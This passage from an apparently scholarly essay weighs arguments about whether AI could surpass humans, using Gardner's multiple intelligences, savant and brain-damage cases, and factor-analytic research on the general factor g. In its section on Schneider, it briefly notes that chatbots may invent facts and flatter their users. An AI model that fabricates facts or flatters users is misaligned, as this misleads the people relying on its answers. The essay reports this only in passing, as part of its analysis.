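The second assumption, about growth, is harder to defend, and it fails if returns diminish. If the first system is 10% better than its makers, the next 5% better than the first, the next 2.5% better than that, and so on, ability levels off about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers acknowledges this possibility. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions with too little support and that Chalmers's defense does not overcome the case for skepticism. Replacing intelligence with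 G does not answer this objection, since G must grow in the same way, but the objection would be just as serious if intelligence were a single ability.

### Can one system beat the specialists?

Kelly's better argument is that trade-offs will prevent a dominant machine from existing. He compares an all-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He argues that "you cannot optimize every dimension" and that a large general mind will always lose to specialized ones at their own tasks.

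The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended this claim in a 2017 essay, since republished on The Intrinsic Perspective. He begins with the "no free lunch" theorems of Wolpert and Macready, under which any algorithm that does better than others on one class of problems must do worse on another. For example, someone might try to predict whether a light that has flashed on, off, on, off will next be on or off. If both are equally likely whatever the pattern so far, a person who expects the pattern to continue will be right half the time, the same as someone who guesses at random.

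The theorems depend on giving all possible problems equal weight. Legg and Hutter answered a similar objection by saying that their formula does not weight problems equally, so the standard theorems do not apply to it. Possible problems are not all equally likely in the real world either, since patterns there often continue. A commenter on Hoel's essay pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems.

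Hoel knows the theorems are limited in this way and relies on a looser principle, that getting better in one respect generally means getting worse in another. He asks the reader to imagine an organism that is fitter than every existing species in each species' own environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but evolution could not produce it. Similarly, he says, no single brain or network will play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story, factor enormous numbers and move with agility. He also cites research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games.

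The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than Kelly needs. Hoel's organism has to beat every specialist at its specialty, whereas a machine that is smarter than humans only has to beat humans, who are generalists too. Suppose five specialist programs each score 10 in a different ability, while a general system scores 8 in all five abilities and a person scores 6 in all five. The general system loses to every specialist, as Kelly predicts, but it outscores the person in all five.

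Kelly would be right if humans were already so close to the limits of what a mind can do that no machine could surpass them in one ability without falling below them in another. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post by Kaura replying to both Kelly and Hoel, gives reasons to doubt that humans are that close. Human brains have to run on little energy, shed heat, fit through the birth canal and send signals along slow nerve fibers. Evolution also selected them for reproduction and group life rather than for solving technical problems. A machine avoids many of these constraints but will have limits of its own, and nobody knows where those are.

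Kaura also points out that mental abilities tend to correlate positively in people, whereas a strict trade-off would seem to predict that people who are better at one are worse at another. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because abilities can correlate across people even if each brain has to trade one against another. Similarly, people with large kitchens tend to have large bedrooms because some people can afford bigger houses, but within a fixed floor area, enlarging the kitchen still takes space from the bedroom. The correlations do suggest that some brains have more resources to divide among abilities than others, and a machine could have more than any brain.

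Hoel partly revised his view in a later note to the essay. He writes that individual agents can now do well at several tasks without the switching between modules he had described, and he expects AI as general as human intelligence in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

Even a clear success by a general system could be open to dispute. Suppose a general-purpose model designed new proteins that worked in the laboratory, while specialized programs suggested some of the designs and chose which ones to test. This would count against the idea that a general system, like a Swiss army knife, does many things but none of them very well. But it would not show that the general model could have done as well alone, let alone better than the best specialist.

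Such a case would also make it less clear what Kelly means by "no one entity". A general system that can use specialized programs, as a person uses a calculator, has much less need to excel at everything itself. Kaura expects such a system to use these programs better than slower human minds can. If the general model and its tools count as one system, a trade-off inside the model limits the whole system much less.

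### Systems that lead in only some abilities

Trade-offs may still leave AI systems with very uneven abilities, like the one in the table. There may then be no answer to whether such a system is smarter than a person, and Kelly's complaint about the phrase "smarter than humans" would be justified. But the system could still be dangerous. If it found flaws in software better than any security expert, it could do enormous damage, or prevent it, even if it was terrible at writing music and couldn't do simple manual tasks. Whether it caused or prevented damage would depend on who controlled it and what its goals were.

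Kaura points out that humans have power over tardigrades without being better than them at everything. Tardigrades are microscopic animals that can survive conditions fatal to humans, but people could clear a square kilometer of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades cannot do the same to people. Kaura argues that the list of important problems that are trivial for an AI but impossible for people would not have to grow very long to become worrying.

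Felten expects people to live for quite a while with machines that are better at some aspects of intelligence and worse at others, as he says they already have for years. If machine intelligence remains a set of different abilities, he thinks machines will overtake people gradually, in one ability after another. There would then be no single date on which AI became smarter than humans, and people would have to test a system's abilities one at a time to learn what it could do to them or for them.

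## Evidence from brain damage, savants and prodigies

Gardner's theory grew out of his work at the Boston Veterans Administration Hospital with patients who had strokes, tumors and other brain injuries. In *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2025) recalls being fascinated in 1969 to learn that an injury could take away one capacity, such as language, reading, music or the recognition of faces. He developed his list of intelligences by asking what such losses might reveal about the kinds of mind people can develop.

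### Music and the eight criteria

A candidate intelligence had to pass a preliminary test before Gardner applied his eight criteria. *Illusory Intelligences?* (White, 2008) explains that it had to be a set of skills for solving problems and finding new ones, and had to matter in human cultures. Music passed. Recognizing faces, which Gardner himself cannot do, failed because he thought that cultures did not value it highly. White finds this hard to believe, since social life would hardly be possible if most people could not recognize their relatives and colleagues. The exclusion is also awkward because face recognition does well on the first of the eight criteria, since a brain injury can destroy it.

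| Criterion | How music does |
|---|---|
| Brain damage can isolate it | Some patients lose music and keep language, and others lose language and keep music |
| Savants, prodigies or other exceptional people have it | Music is a common savant skill |
| It has core mental operations | Handling pitch, rhythm and timbre (the quality of a sound) |
| It develops in its own way toward expert performance | From an infant's first singing to a skilled composer's work |
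| It has a plausible evolutionary history | Disputed |
| Laboratory tasks support it | Mixed |
| Ability tests support it | Weak |
| People can express it in symbols | Musical notation |

*What is specific to music processing?* (2003) acknowledges the common view that music did not evolve for its own sake but came along with more useful abilities, language among them, but argues that people are born with musical predispositions. Its main evidence is congenital amusia, a disorder present from birth that seemed to affect only music. However, *The Mechanism of Speech Processing in Congenital Amusia* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) found that thirteen Mandarin speakers with the disorder were also worse at telling spoken words apart than thirteen without it. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, so a weakness in hearing pitch can affect both music and language.

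Ability tests provide little evidence that music is a separate intelligence. The schoolboys Spearman studied tended to rank similarly in music and other subjects, and *Music and speech prosody* reports a clear correlation between music lessons and general intelligence.

### Two patients with opposite losses

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient loses music but keeps language and another loses language but keeps music. The first patient alone does not prove that the two abilities are separate, because music may be more demanding, so that mild damage to some shared resource affects it first. The second patient makes this explanation much less likely, because music would then have to be both more and less demanding than language.

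*Pure global amusia in a professional opera singer* (Priftis and Giordano, 2026) describes a woman, MK, who had a stroke in the right side of her brain at 40. Eight and a half months later her speech was fluent, she could read and write, and she made no errors in calculation. Her reasoning and long-term memory were normal, but she could no longer sing in tune. Another professional opera singer rated recordings of her on a scale from 1 to 7 and gave her 4 for intervals, 3 for scales and an average of 2.3 for passages from three operas she used to perform. He could hardly believe she had been a professional. When she heard six famous operas without the words, she knew at once that they were familiar but could not name any of them.

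Priftis and Giordano call her disorder "pure" because they found no other cognitive deficit. But their table contains one poor score, for repeating digits backward, which fell in the lowest of the test's five bands.

*Aphasia in a Composer* (Luria, Tsvetkova and Futer, 1965) describes the opposite loss in the Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin. A stroke left him with aphasia, a disorder of language, but without amusia. Together, his case and MK's are good evidence that language and music depend partly on different processes in the brain.

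However, double dissociations also occur within Gardner's eight categories. MK lost melody but could still read a score aloud in the correct rhythm. LSJ, the patient in *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, lost her knowledge about music but kept many musical abilities. She could not name the composer of any of 61 famous classical pieces, and she did no better than chance when choosing from three names. *Modularity of music processing* (Peretz and Coltheart, 2003) describes the music faculty as a set of separable components. If every separable component were an intelligence, there would be far more than eight.

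Brain damage often affects several abilities together, too. The composer Maurice Ravel developed a brain disease that impaired both his speech and his ability to compose, though *Expressive amusia and aphasia* notes that he could still appreciate music. Abilities can also recover together. *Auditory and Cognitive Deficits Associated with Acquired Amusia after Stroke* reports that patients whose music perception improved most in the three months after a stroke tended to improve in attention and verbal memory.

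None of these cases can show that abilities are uncorrelated in healthy people. In the example of the five pupils, marks in mathematics and French correlated at 0.8. If one pupil later had a stroke and lost French but not mathematics, doctors would learn that an injury can separate the two abilities, but the correlation measured before the stroke would still be 0.8. Abilities that depend on different parts of the brain can be correlated across people, for instance because good health or good schooling improves them all.

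It is probably true both that a stroke can impair one of musical and language ability and spare the other, and that the two are associated in the general population. *Singing abilities in children with Specific Language Impairment (SLI)* describes a study in which Jones and colleagues asked 864 people with no history of language problems to detect wrong notes in popular tunes. The 35 who did very badly also tended to be weak at noticing the separate sounds in words.

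### Savants and prodigies

*Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of FC, an autistic savant who had a vocabulary of only ten words at age six. As an adult, he could name a note without hearing another for reference (absolute pitch) and work out the day of the week for a given date.

| Test | FC's result | For comparison |
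|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 68 | Average 100 |
| Verbal comprehension | 60 | Average 100 |
| Processing speed | 54 | Average 100 |
| Perceptual organization | 93 | Average 100 |
| Raven's Progressive Matrices (visual pattern puzzles) | 95th percentile | Average 50th percentile |
| Naming notes by ear | 60 correct | Out of 60 |
| Weekdays of past dates | 9 correct | Out of 10 |
| Weekdays of future dates | 9 correct | Out of 10 |

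FC's IQ of 68 is a misleading summary of his uneven abilities. His verbal weakness clearly did not prevent him from having a superb ear. But he is a poor example of talent without general reasoning ability, because he scored higher than about 95% of people on Raven's matrices, a major test of reasoning.

FC's talents were also connected to each other. He explained that he used musical notes to work out dates, with C as Monday, D as Tuesday and so on up the scale. White dismisses savant skills as "mechanical" and lacking the flexibility of intelligent behavior. That seems unfair to FC, who invented this system and also composed a melody. Gardner made a similar complaint about White's treatment of the autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire, whose drawings many experts admire.

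Savant skills may even be more common among autistic children with higher IQs. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, analyzed data on 2,744 autistic children. Parents reported at least one exceptional skill in 712 of them, and these children had an average IQ of 96, compared with 76 for the rest. Nobody tested the skills directly, and parents may exaggerate. Still, 20 points is a large difference, and one would expect the opposite if exceptional talent usually came at the expense of other abilities.

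Prodigies provide similarly mixed evidence. In one group of eight child prodigies, all had at least moderately high IQs, but not all had extreme ones. All eight scored in the 99th percentile for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. Working memory is useful in many fields, so a prodigy's talent may depend partly on something broader than a single intelligence, though eight children are too few to settle the matter. White adds that prodigies support Gardner only if their talents are innate, and he thinks the evidence suggests that these talents are acquired.

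### Judgment in applying the criteria

Gardner never required an intelligence to meet all eight criteria. He wrote in 1983 that there was no procedure that any trained researcher could follow to decide whether a candidate qualified, and that the choice was "reminiscent more of an artistic judgment than of a scientific assessment". In 1990 he said he had selected only candidates that met all or most of the criteria.

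White's best example against Gardner is the two personal intelligences, understanding oneself and understanding others. By White's account, Gardner admitted that they had no symbols beyond those of ordinary language, and that there was little positive evidence for them from evolution, exceptional individuals, laboratory tasks or ability tests. Five of the eight criteria are therefore weak, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that an intelligence must meet most of them. Gardner explained that he had included the personal intelligences chiefly because they were of "tremendous importance" in many societies. Their importance is a good reason to study them, but it isn't evidence that either is a separate ability.

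Gardner replied that science always begins with somebody's judgment, and that his criteria brought together the main disciplines relevant to human thought. He challenged White to propose a better set. Gardner is right that a first classification needs no proof, but his challenge does not answer White's objection that nobody can tell when a candidate intelligence has failed the criteria, and so nobody can tell what evidence would refute the list. Two researchers could agree on every fact about music or face recognition and still disagree about whether it was an intelligence.

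### The dispute over brain networks

Neuroscience might have provided a less subjective test. Gardner wrote that each intelligence involves processes "carried out by dedicated neural networks", although he later denied that his theory was neurological. Waterhouse (2023) argues in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* that such networks do not exist. A neuromyth is a popular but unscientific claim about the brain. Waterhouse accepts that the theory was not a neuromyth in 1983, when many neuroscientists thought the brain had separate modules for different kinds of thinking.

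Later research found much more sharing of brain regions between tasks. Waterhouse cites an analysis of more than 2,000 brain-imaging studies, in which Michael Anderson and colleagues found that every region took part in a variety of tasks. The inferior parietal lobe, for example, helps people find verbs, organize actions and understand what others intend to do. Evolution may have produced this overlap by reusing existing circuits for new skills, which takes less energy than building new ones.

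Some of Gardner's supporters believe they have found the networks. Shearer and Karanian reviewed 318 neuroscience studies and concluded that each intelligence had its own "unique neural architecture". Waterhouse replies that their architecture for language included eight regions that make up nearly the entire brain. According to Waterhouse, nobody has carried out the obvious test of measuring brain activity while people perform tasks typical of each intelligence.

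This is a strong argument against dedicated networks but a weaker one against separate abilities. Two networks can use the same regions differently, and some injuries are selective, as MK's was. Skills can also rely on the same machinery without being correlated. A fast typist may play the violin badly, for example, even though both skills use the same fingers.

Gardner's 2025 essay comes closest to a reply to Waterhouse, although it does not mention her. He relies on a review by Miriam Hauptman, Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny, who argue that brain circuits are both specialized and flexible. Blind people navigate with canes and read braille, for instance, and deaf people acquire sign languages. As Gardner says, this supports his view that an intelligence does not depend on a particular sense. But he also accepts that important tasks are not necessarily tied to specific parts of the brain, which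 concedes much of Waterhouse's argument.

The review also describes circuits at the front and sides of the brain that support reasoning across many domains. Gardner recognizes that critics could see these as the basis of IQ, and answers that they "simply constitute" logical-mathematical intelligence. This answer is the least convincing part of the essay. He and his coauthors had refused to count attention as an intelligence because it does not work on a particular kind of material, and reasoning across many domains does not seem to either.

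Neither side's brain evidence can establish whether the intelligences are independent in Gardner's sense. In 1993 Gardner and a colleague, J. Walters, accepted that a significant correlation among the intelligences on appropriate tests would mean they were not independent. Test scores from healthy people are therefore more relevant to this question than maps of the brain.

### Schneider's savant systems

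In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) applies the comparison with savants to large language models rather than to narrow programs such as chess engines. She thinks language models already have a general intelligence, because they combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations. She calls them savants because their abilities are so uneven. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it may also invent facts, flatter its users or behave erratically.

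Schneider uses the comparison to question whether AI must match a normal person's abilities before it becomes superintelligent. She argues that matching them would require developers to make chatbots worse at what they do best, which developers have no reason to do. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent without having a human-like mix of abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her about AI but report objections to the label, particularly from autistic people, who have often been stereotyped as savants. They also suggest that human savants and AI systems both challenge the assumption that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in another. Human savants do not undermine that assumption, because a tendency allows exceptions, and the autistic children with savant skills in Daniel and Menashe's data had higher average IQs than the others.

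The analogy is also a poor guide to how long an AI system's weaknesses will last. Schneider herself notes that companies made early chatbots less erratic by training them further. Developers can also add tools or combine several models. She told Big Think that she expects superintelligence to emerge from savant-like systems "linking together into megasystems", so even lasting weaknesses in each system would not rule out superintelligence.

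## Factor analysis of human ability tests

In 1993, Gardner accepted that correlated test scores would count against the independence of his intelligences. Psychologists had by then been analyzing such correlations for nearly ninety years, and most had settled on a model that partly supports both sides, with a general factor at the top and distinct but correlated abilities below it.

### Extracting factors from correlations

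A factor analysis starts from a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each test. The researcher rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A battery of 46 tests gives 1,035 correlations, which are too many to interpret by reading them, so the researcher tries to describe them with a few factors.

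For example, suppose two tests are verbal and two are spatial, and that tests of the same kind correlate at 0.7 and tests of different kinds at 0.4.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Block rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Block rotation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Paper folding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The simplest method of extraction is principal components analysis. A component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and the first component uses the weights that make people's totals differ most. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always increase the differences.) In this table, those weights are 0.5 for every test. The variance of the weighted sum is called the component's eigenvalue, and here it equals the total of any row, 1 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. Each of the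 four tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of it.

The second component must be uncorrelated with the first and carry as much of the remaining variance as possible. It adds the verbal scores and subtracts the spatial ones, which gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.9, or 22.5% of the variance. People score high on it if they are better with words than with shapes, whatever their overall ability. The remaining two components only separate the tests within each pair, and each has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

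A test's loading on a component is the correlation between them. It equals the test's weight multiplied by the square root of the component's eigenvalue, so every test's loading on the first component is 0.5 × √2.5, or 0.79.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.79 | 0.47 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Block rotation | 0.79 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.39 |
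| Paper folding | 0.79 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Eigenvalue | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of variance | 62.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The same correlations therefore contain a large general component and a clear division between tests that use words and tests that use shapes. Finding either a general factor or separate abilities does not refute the existence of the other.

The size of the first component doesn't show whether there are separate abilities either. If all four tests correlated with each other at 0.5, the first eigenvalue would again be 2.5, but the other three would be 0.5 each and the tests would not form pairs. A theory of independent abilities predicts that tests of the same kind still correlate at 0.7 but tests of different kinds correlate at 0. The eigenvalues would then be 1.7, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.3, with two equally large components and no general component.

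Principal components analysis is often loosely called factor analysis, but its components are built from all the variation in the scores, including measurement error and skills that matter for only one test. Factor analysis proper is meant to explain only the variation that tests share. It treats each score as a sum of shared factors plus a remainder unique to that test. In the example, each test could have a loading of 0.63 on a general factor and 0.55 on either a verbal or a spatial factor. Two verbal tests would then correlate at 0.63² + 0.55², or about 0.7, because they share both factors. A verbal and a spatial test would correlate at 0.63², or about 0.4, because they share only the general factor. Here the general factor accounts for 40% of the variance instead of 62.5%. The verbal and spatial factors together account for 30%, and the remaining 30% is unique to single tests.

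A similar gap appears in real data. *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the scores of 1,409 American adults on many small sets of tests. The first principal component carried about 56% of the variance on average, while the general factor from two methods of factor analysis proper carried about 45%. This difference matters because many researchers have used the first component, which exaggerates the general factor's share of the variance. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) cites a survey of articles published between 1994 and 2006, in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses took the first component as *g*.

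Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Under a common rule, the Kaiser criterion, they keep only components with eigenvalues above 1, since a component with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single test. In the example, they would keep one component and miss the division between words and shapes. In the scree test, researchers plot the eigenvalues in descending order and keep the components that come before the values level off. They would keep two components in the example, because the last two eigenvalues are equally small.

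In practice, the pressure has often been to include too many factors. Major describes a study in which Frazier and Youngstrom found that publishers had greatly increased the number of abilities their intelligence tests were supposed to measure without adding enough subtests to measure them. Identifying a factor takes about three tests, so a model with ten broad abilities needs about 30, more than most studies have.

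### From Thurstone to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Thurstone's separate abilities are correlated with each other, so one can factor-analyze them as if they were tests. In the example, the verbal and spatial factors correlate at 0.57. This is higher than the 0.4 between individual tests because each test measures its factor imperfectly. A factor extracted from correlations among factors is called a second-order factor. Cucina and Byle (2017), in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, note that Thurstone rejected *g* when he proposed his seven abilities but later accepted it as a second-order factor.

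This gave psychologists a hierarchical model, with narrow abilities such as spelling at the bottom, broad abilities such as reading and writing above them, and usually *g* at the top. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, objected to the top level and replaced *g* with several general capacities. The best known are fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems such as pattern puzzles, and crystallized intelligence, which consists of learned knowledge and skills such as vocabulary. Cattell's student John Horn added more broad abilities and denied that *g* was an ability at all. Their broad factors have lasted well. *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025), a reanalysis of data they published in 1966, reports results in line with current models, except that the factor they called general speediness splits into two.

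The American psychologist John Carroll then tried to unify the field. In *Human cognitive abilities* (1993), he reanalyzed more than 460 data sets from over seventy years of research and arranged the results in three layers, or strata. According to the review *Giftedness*, these comprise more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle, and *g* at the top. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that the data came from only 19 countries, most of them in Europe or the English-speaking world, and that South Africa was the only African country included.

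Many current intelligence tests, and more recently some attempts to score AI systems, are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which combines these theories. The model now includes the ten broad abilities below, as McGrew names them. The example tasks resemble those in the Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery designed around the model.

| Broad ability | Symbol | Example task |
|---|---|---|
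| Fluid reasoning | Gf | Working out the rule that sorts a set of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Gc | Naming pictured objects, answering general knowledge questions |
| Quantitative knowledge | Gq | Doing written calculations |
| Reading and writing | Grw | Spelling words, understanding a passage |
| Short-term working memory | Gwm | Repeating a list of digits backward |
| Visual-spatial processing | Gv | Recognizing a block after someone has rotated it |
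| Auditory processing | Ga | Blending separate speech sounds into a word |
| Learning efficiency | Gl | Learning the names of unfamiliar characters |
| Retrieval fluency | Gr | Naming as many foods as possible in a minute |
| Processing speed | Gs | Quickly finding two identical numbers in a row |

*Giftedness* mentions a later version with 16 broad abilities. The list of ten omits bodily skill and the ability to understand oneself or other people, though researchers have proposed adding emotional intelligence. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the battery tests, so these omissions are not evidence that such abilities are unimportant or depend on *g*.

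The name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory" suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock arranged the label with Horn and Carroll in 1999 because he needed a convenient term for the theory behind two tests then in development. Horn and Carroll were later annoyed that people took it to mean they had settled their differences, since Carroll believed in *g* and Horn did not. McGrew, who worked with both of them, recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

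Some critics also said the reasoning was circular, because the publishers of the Woodcock-Johnson tests had used the model to design their tests and then cited the results as support for the model. McGrew accepts that this criticism was fair at first, but replies that a later analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, supported the model's classification of all but one of 66 tests.

### Models with and without a general factor

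The dispute between Carroll and Horn matters for the pluralist argument, whose first premise denies that there is an important general ability. It has been hard to settle with test scores, and the example of four tests shows why. The following three models all reproduce its correlations exactly:

- a verbal factor and a spatial factor that correlate at 0.57, with no *g* (Horn's view);
- a verbal factor and a spatial factor that are both influenced by *g*, which affects the tests only through them (the higher-order model);
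- a general factor that affects every test directly, plus a verbal and a spatial factor that are unrelated to it (the bifactor model).

With more tests and more factors, the models make slightly different predictions, so researchers can compare how well each one fits. In May 2003, a few weeks before Carroll died, he and McGrew analyzed the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 Woodcock-Johnson tests. McGrew completed the work in 2022. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 of the 46 were at least 0.50. McGrew concluded that the results favored Carroll's model over Horn's, but he reports in a footnote that the three models he compared fit about equally well. On an index where 1 means a perfect fit, the bifactor model scored 0.890, the model without *g* 0.880 and the higher-order model 0.871. He adds that choosing between them would require theoretical reasons,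 so these figures are weak evidence against Horn's model.

Cucina and Byle compared only the two kinds of model that include *g*. They wrote the difference as equations. In the bifactor model, each test has its own direct relation to *g*:

test score = *a* × *g* + *b* × broad ability + unique part

In the higher-order model, *g* reaches the test only through the broad ability:

test score = *c* × broad ability + unique part

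broad ability = *d* × *g* + unique part

In the four-test example, *c* is 0.84 and *d* is 0.76. Verbal ability seems to explain 0.84², or about 70%, of the differences in vocabulary, but 40 of those 70 percentage points come from *g*. Cucina and Byle compare this to a large power plant that sends electricity to a city through a small one. Someone looking only at the last stretch of cable would think the small plant produced all the power.

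Cucina and Byle collected 58 data sets with a total of 1.7 million test takers, and the bifactor model fit significantly better than the higher-order model in 164 of 166 comparisons. The bifactor model has an advantage in such comparisons, however, because it allows each test a separate loading on *g*. In earlier simulations, measures of fit favored it 64% to 83% of the time even when the data came from a higher-order model. Cucina and Byle answer that it fit better more often than this bias can explain. A study of young children, *Factor Structure of the KABC-II at Ages 5 and 6*, did not find that the bifactor model fit better, and its bifactor models produced impossible results, such as negative variances, more often than its higher-order models did.

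In *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies* (2018), Benson, Beaujean and colleagues reanalyzed some of Carroll's data with newer methods and concluded that he had probably extracted too many broad factors from most of the data sets. They also found that almost none of these factors had much value for interpreting a person's scores once *g* was taken into account. If they are right, the middle layer of the hierarchy, which most resembles a theory of multiple intelligences, has the weakest support.

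A pluralist can still agree with Horn that *g* is not an ability, but Horn's broad abilities are correlated whether or not a model includes *g*. None of these models describes independent abilities, whereas Gardner claims that his intelligences are independent.

### General factors from different tests

Thurstone's main objection in 1934 was that different batteries might produce different general factors, with no way to decide which was the real *g*. If the invented battery in the example had four verbal and two spatial tests, with the same correlations as before, the first component would become more verbal, with loadings of 0.84 for the verbal tests and 0.66 for the spatial ones instead of 0.79 for every test. Horn made the same complaint, calling *g* a hodgepodge of distinct abilities. Even Carroll wrote that a general factor is "flavored" by the abilities that go into it.

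Researchers can check how serious this is by giving the same people several batteries and correlating the general factors. Wendy Johnson and colleagues did this in 2004 with three batteries of 11 to 17 tests. Floyd and colleagues give the correlations between the general factors as 0.99, 0.99 and 1.0. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the study with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. All the correlations were at least 0.95, except some involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, the lowest of which was 0.77. That battery had only four tests, all very similar pattern puzzles.

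The statistical model estimates these correlations between factors with measurement error removed, so people's actual scores on two batteries would agree less closely. Even so, the correlations are the best evidence against Thurstone's objection. Reasonably varied batteries seem to give the same general factor, even when different people designed them for different purposes, though Thurstone was right that a narrow battery gives a distorted one, as the pattern puzzles did.

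Another way to check is to move a test from one battery to another and see whether its loading on *g* changes. The psychologist Robert Thorndike did this in 1987 with 65 tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to select aircrew. He divided 48 of them into six batteries of eight and inserted each of the other 17 into every battery in turn. Tests with high loadings in one battery usually had high loadings in the others. The correlation between the loadings in two batteries was typically 0.85, though for one pair it was only 0.52.

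Floyd and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven inserted tests and varied the size of the batteries. In batteries of eight, the loading of a verbal comprehension test ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, depending on which other tests were present. The loading of a test of quickly matching numbers varied more, from 0.45 to 0.70. In batteries of two, the verbal comprehension loading ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. All these figures come from one method of factor analysis proper. Floyd and colleagues concluded that loadings are highly dependable if researchers sample tests broadly and avoid principal components.

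Major was less reassured. He noted that 43% of the tests in Floyd's batteries measured verbal knowledge, reading or writing, which helps explain the high loadings for verbal comprehension. He repeated the study with tests from a Minnesota study of twins raised apart. The loadings at first looked even more dependable than Floyd's, but largely because he had used a more varied set of tests. He concluded that small batteries do not measure *g* accurately enough for theoretical research, particularly with principal components. The two studies' numbers mostly agree. A loading from a large, varied battery is fairly trustworthy, while one from a handful of tests is a rough estimate.

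### Evidence from outside the West

Carroll's mostly Western data left open whether *g* was a product of Western schooling or culture. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, searched for existing test scores from non-Western countries that had not industrialized. They found 97 samples totaling 52,340 people. In 71 samples, a single factor was enough to describe the correlations. The other 26 had more than one factor, and in 23 of these the factors were correlated and produced a single second-order factor. Of the remaining three, one had several second-order factors by one method but not by another, and the second stage of the analysis was impossible in the other two. The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, about the same as in Western samples.

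Warne said in a statement from his university, Utah Valley University, that they had looked for places where a culture-specific trait would be least likely to appear. A smaller study, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, gave 11 tests to 217 adults in Ecuador and found that all 55 correlations between the tests were positive.

This is strong evidence that the positive manifold is not limited to rich Western countries. Warne and Burningham also say that intelligence is likely a universal human trait, but that claim assumes that *g* is intelligence. People in some of these countries would not equate the two. Traditional ideas of intelligence in China and Zimbabwe, for example, include social skill and wisdom, and a battery that doesn't test these cannot show whether they correlate with the abilities it does test.

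Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component has a positive loading on every test, whatever produced the correlations, so finding a general factor is less of a discovery than it may sound. A century of data has shown three things that could have turned out otherwise: the correlations are almost always positive, they are fairly large, and the same people tend to score high on different test batteries.

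### Differences between people and the structure of a mind

All these results describe how people differ from one another. They do not show that the mind has a general-purpose part at the top and specialized parts below. A pattern found across people may not hold within one person. Skilled typists, for example, tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a single typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes.

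Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether something similar happens with cognitive abilities. They paid 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties to perform nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days. This let them check, for each person separately, whether he or she remembered more words on the days when he or she compared numbers quickly. The pattern of correlations varied from person to person, and *g* was much weaker within people than between them.

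The study shows that correlations across a group do not reveal how one person's mind is organized, but it does not show that each person's abilities are really independent. People's performance changes from day to day for reasons such as motivation, which may have little to do with why one person is generally better than another. Practice also seems to have changed what some of the tasks measured. The speed tasks correlated at 0.58 with a standard test of speed before the 100 days and at only 0.28 afterward.

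Research on children supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) followed children in four studies and found that *g* was strong at each age but very weakly related to how individual children developed. One study tested children in three successive years. The correlations among the tests were very stable, but the children who improved across many tasks in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. Some of the other analyses are less convincing because they relied partly on simulated scores for years when the children weren't tested.

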